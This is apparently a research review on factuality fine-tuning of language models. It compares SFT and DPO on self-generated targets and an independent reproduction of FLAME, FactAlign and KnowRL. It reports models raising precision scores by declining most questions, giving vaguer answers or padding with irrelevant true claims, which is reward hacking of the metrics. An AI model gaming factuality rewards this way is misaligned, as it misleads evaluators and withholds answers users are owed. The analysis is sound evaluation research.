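| Explanation | Effect of SFT | Effect of DPO | Claims that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model imitates a better-informed writer | Some harm as soon as the model picks up the writer's manner | More harm if the rejected answers leave more details out | New claims about unfamiliar people |
| New facts damage old ones | Harm that grows as the model memorises the targets | Harm to the extent that DPO makes the model store new facts | Claims the model used to get right |
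| DPO exaggerates the difference between sources | None, because there is no rejected answer | Large harm, even if the model knows every fact | Additional claims in the exaggerated style |

In the pilot, SFT on retrieval-augmented biographies added about two unsupported claims and removed almost no supported ones. If the gap is real, imitation explains it better than lost knowledge does. DPO did much more harm, also mainly by adding false claims, but only when the preferred and rejected answers came from different sources. Two other results fit the imitation explanation. Gu and colleagues saw similar harm with a loss that apparently rewarded only true sentences, and Finlayson and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when they used human answers as the preferred examples and the model's own as the rejected ones, even though the model had passages in its prompt.

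*EVER* is the clearest counterexample. It trained on preferred answers written with retrieved passages, and the score rose even though the sources differed in the same way, perhaps because the chat model's style was already settled.

The experiments on unknown facts are less useful for understanding DPO. Gekhman and colleagues mention the *FLAME* pilot and suggest that new facts in the retrieved passages explain its result. But they tested only SFT, on answers a few words long, and left DPO for later work. Answers that short have almost no style for a model to imitate or exaggerate. They also force the model to name something, whereas it can leave a detail out of a biography.

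### An experiment to separate the explanations

The pilot changed the facts and the writing at the same time. A better experiment would vary them separately. Researchers would first take the facts in the Wikipedia articles of several hundred people and sort them into known and unknown by repeated sampling. They would then build four sets of biographies:

| | Written without passages | Written with passages |
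|---|---|---|
| **Known facts only** | The model's own biography, with false and unknown claims replaced by known facts | A biography the model writes from passages that contain only known facts |
| **Some unknown facts** | The same biography, with some known facts replaced by unknown ones | A biography the model writes from passages that contain the same unknown facts |

All four sets would need to contain the same number of true claims and be about the same length. The edits in the left-hand column should change as few words as possible. A fact the model doesn't know is improbable under the model by definition, so the comparison works only if the text around that fact stays in the model's own wording.

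For each set, researchers would train one model with SFT and another with DPO, using the model's unedited biography as the rejected answer in these DPO runs. They would repeat each run several times and save the model at regular intervals. An additional DPO run would take both answers from the right-hand column and insert errors into the rejected one, so that both answers come from the same source.

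The tests should measure more than precision. Having each model write biographies of new people would show how many supported and unsupported claims it makes, and how often it leaves out details it doesn't know. Short questions about facts the model already knew well before fine-tuning, and that appear in none of the targets, would show whether it has forgotten anything.

If unknown facts cause the harm, both sets in the bottom row would do harm, regardless of who wrote the text. Imitation would appear early in training, when the model gives more details about unfamiliar people but still answers the short questions correctly. Damage to old knowledge would appear later, when the model starts to get those questions wrong. If the contrast between sources causes the harm, DPO would do harm with both sets in the right-hand column, even the one with only known facts, and SFT would not. The harm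 should then disappear in the run where both answers were written with passages.

Sorting the facts takes the most compute. Gekhman and colleagues used 170 answers for each fact. At that rate, 500 biographies with 20 facts each would need about 1.7 million short answers, roughly a ninth of the 15 million they generated for their study.

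## Whether self-generated targets improve accuracy or only make answers more cautious

In most published experiments, training a model on the best of its own answers raised its factual precision. The case for self-generated targets rests largely on this result, but a model can also raise its precision by saying less. If a model used to give the wrong birthplace for a botanist, its precision could improve because it now gives the right one or because it leaves the birthplace out. Leaving it out is better than giving a false one, but Tian and colleagues argued that fine-tuning could do more, by making a model give a correct answer such as "Paris" more consistently.

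### Four ways to raise precision without knowing more

Suppose again that a model's biography of the botanist makes 12 claims, and the evidence supports 7 of them. Each change in the table raises precision from 58% to 83%, but only the last requires the model to recall more about her.

| Change to the biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | Specific true facts about her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
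| None | 12 | 7 | 58% | 7 |
| Fewer claims | 6 | 5 | 83% | 5 |
| Vaguer claims | 12 | 10 | 83% | 7 |
| More claims beside the point | 30 | 25 | 83% | 7 |
| Better recall | 12 | 10 | 83% | 10 |

The shorter biography leaves out four false claims and two true ones. The vaguer one replaces three false claims with safe ones, such as "born in the twentieth century" for a wrong year. The padded one keeps all the errors and adds 18 true statements about botany. Detail, the number of supported claims, falls only for the shorter biography. The vaguer biography has the same precision and detail as the one with better recall, and the padded biography scores higher on both.

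Refusals change a model's average precision over a set of prompts. If a model's biographies of three people have precisions of 83%, 58% and 33%, the average is 58%. If it declines to write about the last two people and the score ignores refusals, as FActScore does, the average becomes 83%. If each refusal instead counts as zero, the average falls to 28%.

Testing a model on short questions that it must answer can show whether its recall has improved or it has only become more cautious. If it has only become more cautious, it will get no more of them right than before.

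### An independent attempt to reproduce *FLAME*

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods, including *FLAME* and FactAlign. To reproduce *FLAME*, they retrained four versions of Llama 2 70B. They did not have the original code or reward models, so they rebuilt the training data from public prompts and used a different factuality judge and retriever. They also had to replace the version of GPT-4 that had compared how helpful the answers were, because it had been retired.

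The table shows the published and reproduced FActScores on the 183 biographies. The other columns come from the reproduction. Win rates are again relative to the standard procedure, SFT on human answers followed by DPO for helpfulness.

| Training | Biographies, published | Biographies, reproduced | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 53.9 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 26.1% |
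| Standard procedure | 42.3 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT on *FLAME*'s mixture | 49.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 54.2 | 19.3% |
| Full *FLAME* | 47.9 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 50.9 | 37.7% |

Full *FLAME* beat the standard procedure by 2.6 points on biographies, less than half the published gain of 5.6. The advantage of self-generated SFT targets over human ones fell from 4.8 points to 0.7, and a gap that small could easily be noise on 183 biographies. Most of *FLAME*'s remaining advantage came from a smaller loss during DPO, which lowered the score by 0.4 points in *FLAME* and 2.3 in the standard procedure.

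The replication did not support the claim that improving accuracy does not reduce helpfulness. *FLAME*'s win rate was 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper, and correcting for answer length raised it only to 38.6%. The substituted reward models may have contributed. But SFT doesn't use reward models, so they can't explain why SFT on *FLAME*'s mixture had a lower win rate than SFT on human answers. The mixture also lacked some answer-grading examples that Lin and colleagues had included, so the self-generated text may not be the cause either.

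Amatya and colleagues give no claim counts for the 70B models, so their results can't show whether the 2.6 points came from more true claims or from shorter answers. They also trained each version once and did not rerun the 7B pilot.

### The same methods on a newer model

The original papers used different models, prompts and judges, so Amatya and colleagues also applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models the same way. They scored the long answers with VeriScore, counting an answer with no claims as zero precision. The table compares the untrained model with the one trained by *FLAME*'s method.

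| Test | Untrained | *FLAME* |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: supported claims | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Biographies: unsupported claims | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Biographies: average precision | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| Alpaca Fact: supported claims | 19.9 | 18.2 |
| Alpaca Fact: average precision | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| SimpleQA: questions declined | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| SimpleQA: correct, of all questions | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| SimpleQA: correct, of those attempted | 18.1% | 21.5% |

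On SimpleQA, caution alone could explain the result. Out of 1,000 questions, the untrained model attempted 188 and got 34 right, while the *FLAME* model attempted 149 and got 32 right. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, although the *FLAME* model gave two fewer correct answers.

The biographies also became shorter, with fewer true claims and fewer false ones. If we pool the claims from all the biographies, precision rises slightly, from 43% to 45%. But the average precision per biography falls, which could happen if more biographies contained no claims and so counted as zero. On both biographies and Alpaca Fact, the loss of recall was statistically significant, but the change in average precision was not.

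This is a weak test of self-generated targets, because the SFT answers did not come from the model being trained. Amatya and colleagues reused the set they had built for the 70B reproduction, which contained answers by Llama 2 70B and by people. They also trained low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model. Meta had already post-trained Llama 3.1 extensively, so it may have had less to gain than the pre-trained Llama 2.

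KnowRL, a reinforcement-learning method in the same comparison, is a clearer case of misleading accuracy. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the developers' released model raised reported accuracy from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But this accuracy is calculated only over the questions the model answered. Refusals rose from 10% of the questions to 93%, and correct answers fell from nine to two.

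This behaviour is unsurprising given KnowRL's reward. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ points on average. That is more than the 1 point for refusing only when $p$ is above two-thirds, so a model that is right 2% of the time should almost always refuse.

### A gain without shorter answers

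FactAlign provides the best evidence in the reproduction that training on a model's own answers can do more than shorten them. Amatya and colleagues compared the model Huang and Chen released with the Llama 3 8B model it was trained from, using 190 prompts about specific people, places and other subjects.

| | Llama 3 8B | After FactAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Supported | 30.5 | 32.4 |
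| Unsupported | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Precision | 67.5% | 73.0% |

Supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported ones fell by 19%, while the total number of claims hardly changed. The scoring method, SAFE, checks whether claims are relevant to the prompt, so padding is unlikely to explain the increase in supported claims. The model could still have replaced some precise claims with vaguer ones. $F_1@100$, which combines precision and detail, rose by 2.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the original paper.

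When Amatya and colleagues trained a Gemma 2B model themselves, it lost 2.6 points, whereas the published one gained 24.8. But they had left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed with the factual answers. Without that data, Huang and Chen's own model also got worse, scoring 0.4 points below its starting point and often repeating itself. The failed run is therefore better evidence of the data mixture's importance than of the effect of self-generated answers. On Llama 3.1, FactAlign's biographies were also no better than the untrained model's, with 11.7 supported claims and a precision of 34.3%.

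### Matching the lengths of the two answers

Chen and colleagues (first posted August 2025) explain why self-generated pairs tend to favour short answers. If two answers differ mainly because one leaves out some false statements, the more precise answer is also shorter, so DPO trains the model to write less.

They tried to remove this pattern from their training data. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote ten answers, reasoning about the facts before each one. They then chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, subject to two conditions:

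$$P_w-P_l>0.1, \qquad \left|1-\frac{\ell_w}{\ell_l}\right|\le 0.1$$

Here $P$ is precision and $\ell$ is length, and the subscripts $w$ and $l$ again mark the preferred and rejected answers. A preferred answer of 245 words can be paired with a rejected one of 260, but one of 200 words can't, because it is 23% shorter. Filtering the pairs this way left about 3,700 from 4,000 prompts.

Chen and colleagues first trained the model with SFT on its most precise answers to a separate set of prompts. They then used either DPO or online reinforcement learning, which repeatedly sampled four new answers to a prompt and made those with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows averages over six sets of prompts, with win rates measured against the untrained model.

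| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT raised precision by 11 points but removed a quarter of the supported claims, so at least part of the gain came from making fewer claims. DPO on length-matched pairs raised precision further and brought detail above its original level. The judge preferred the resulting model's answers in only 38% of comparisons, even though the model had become more accurate by these two usual measures.

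### True claims that don't answer the question

The experiments with different rewards suggest a reason for that low win rate. For an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$, the full reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,R$$

$R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much detail counts, and $\mu$ controls how much relevance counts. Without these weights, a botanist's biography with 4 true claims out of 4 scores 0.80, while one with 10 out of 12 scores 0.77. With $\lambda=0.1$, the more detailed biography scores higher, at 1.01 against 0.96.

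| Reward | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest scores for both but the least helpful answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added true but general statements barely related to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

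The version with a reward for relevance provides the strongest published evidence of a real gain. It made about 11 fewer unsupported claims per answer and 5.5 more supported ones, and the judge slightly preferred its answers. When asked about Bellevue Hospital, the untrained model invented a founder and a figure for emergency visits. The trained model left these out and added the street address. But VeriScore provided both the reward and the final score, although with different underlying models, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

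Amatya and colleagues did not find this joint improvement. In their run, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, and it rose by 2.8 points on Alpaca Fact while supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. They trained an adapter for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, so the run does not confirm or refute the published result.

The short run can't account for everything, though. In the original work, SFT alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the released SFT data, but their model only improved from 35.1% to 35.3%. Before SFT, their model also scored 9 points higher than the same model in the original paper, which shows how much the scoring set-ups differed.

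The reproduction confirmed that irrelevant claims can receive a high reward. One model, when asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, answered that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the factual part of the reward. The model was trained without the relevance term, but a later run that included the term produced similar behavior.

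Irrelevant supported claims appeared in roughly two-fifths of the biographies from every model that wrote at length, so training did not create the problem. When Amatya and colleagues removed these claims, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 28.3% and the *FLAME* model's fell from 33.8% to 29.4%. The *FLAME* model was then slightly ahead, but the difference was not significant.

### Rewarding only answers without an error

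*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reports a test that separates caution from recall. Its method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, gives an answer 1 point if a judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Omissions and claims that the pages don't mention aren't counted as errors, so "I don't know" scores the same as a correct answer.

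With that reward alone, a model could get the highest possible score by always declining. The training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With a small $\beta$, this removes nearly all the wrong answers and leaves the ratio of right answers to refusals unchanged. If the original model answered a question correctly 10% of the time, answered wrongly 85% of the time and declined 5% of the time, the optimal model would answer correctly about 67% of the time and decline about 33% of the time.

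Training could therefore make a model more accurate on its training questions. On a new question, the model has to identify without help which of its possible answers is right, or at least detect that it is uncertain.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 8B against training on selected self-generated answers. For SFT, they used the most precise of eight answers to each prompt. For DPO, they used the pair with the largest difference in precision and less than a 10% difference in length. The table shows the share of claims or answers that were wrong, then the share of answers that were correct when the prompt required a best guess. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

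| Training | Biographies: wrong claims | PopQA: wrong, may decline | PopQA: correct, must answer | GPQA: correct, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 71.2% | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| SFT on own answers | 75.3% | 70.4% | 20.4% | 47.9% |
| DPO on own answers | 66.9% | 65.2% | 18.6% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 43.6% | 19.6% | 47.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 45.8% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 48.8% |

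The binary reward greatly reduced errors by teaching the model to leave out what it was likely to get wrong. It hardly changed the number of questions the model could answer when it had to. When allowed to decline, the model declined 55% of the PopQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

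This caution is much more useful than shortening every answer by half, which would also have removed about half of the correct claims. It also requires the model to have some internal sign of which claims are doubtful, consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' evidence that models store information about correctness that their answers don't show.

The results for self-generated DPO targets are less encouraging. The share of wrong claims in biographies fell by 9 points, but the model got slightly fewer questions right when it was forced to answer. The smaller Qwen3 4B showed the same pattern. This is the most direct evidence on whether self-generated targets improve recall, and it suggests that they make the model more cautious instead. But the questions were short and the differences small, and a model might choose better facts for a biography without getting more of these questions right.

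The result depends strongly on how the reward defines an error. With VeriScore as the reward, the model wrote vaguer answers and added irrelevant facts, which lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the binary reward, the win rate was 53.9%. But when Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty for drifting too small, the model earned the binary reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

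### How much the scores depend on the judge

Even careful counts of supported claims depend on which source the judge checks. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web searches and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, and precision fell by about 20 points. The *FLAME* model also moved from just below the untrained model in the ranking to just above it.

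Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one, so many of the apparent errors were supported after all. A model can therefore raise its score through caution, by leaving out true facts that are hard to find online. The researchers also agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to call a claim irrelevant, so the filter removed too much.

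Other choices that look minor had large effects:

- Two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- Changing $K$, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, moved $F_1@K$ by more than 10 points for identical answers.
- A different judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA.
- FAITH, the method that produced answers of a few words, had a precision of 10% on Alpaca Fact when answers without claims counted as zero, and 78% when the score left them out.

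Comparing two models with the same judge removes only the errors that affect both equally, so errors that depend on how each model writes remain. A gain of two or three points, such as *FLAME*'s in the reproduction, could therefore reflect a change in style that raises the judge's scores.

### What a fair test must report

A fair test would start with answers sampled from the model being trained, unlike the 8B test of *FLAME*. It would report the number of supported and unsupported claims per prompt, excluding irrelevant ones, and count a refusal as zero claims. It would report the refusal rate separately. People or a second judge would also have to rate how specific the supported claims were to detect vagueness, because all of these scores count a person's century of birth the same as their exact birth year.

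Each model would also answer short questions about the people in its biographies, such as where they were born, once with permission to decline and once without. If training made the model choose the right birthplace more often, its answers should improve when it can't decline. If training only made the model omit doubtful birthplaces, those answers should stay the same, while a larger share of the claims in its biographies should be correct.

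The comparison should also include the untrained model when it is prompted to be cautious. Researchers could instruct it to include only facts it is sure of, vary how strict the instruction is, and plot its supported claims against its unsupported ones. Suppose it makes 9 supported and 6 unsupported claims under a strict instruction. If the trained model also makes 9 and 6, training has achieved nothing that a prompt could not, even if the trained model's precision is far above that of the untrained model's ordinary answers. If the trained model makes 9 and 3, it has at least become better at choosing what to leave out.

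A model might also keep a doubtful claim and label it as doubtful. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to express uncertainty about individual claims, on the grounds that rewarding correctness alone makes it hard to tell reliable claims from speculative ones. For such a model, the test should also check whether claims marked as 80% certain are right about 80% of the time.

The judge in the final test should differ from the one that selected the training answers, and the evidence should come from more than one source. People should also check a sample of the claims, especially those the judge rejected. Researchers would have to train each version several times, for as long as the original method requires. *FLAME*'s 0.7-point advantage from self-generated SFT targets came from one run per version, and a second pair of runs might have reversed it.
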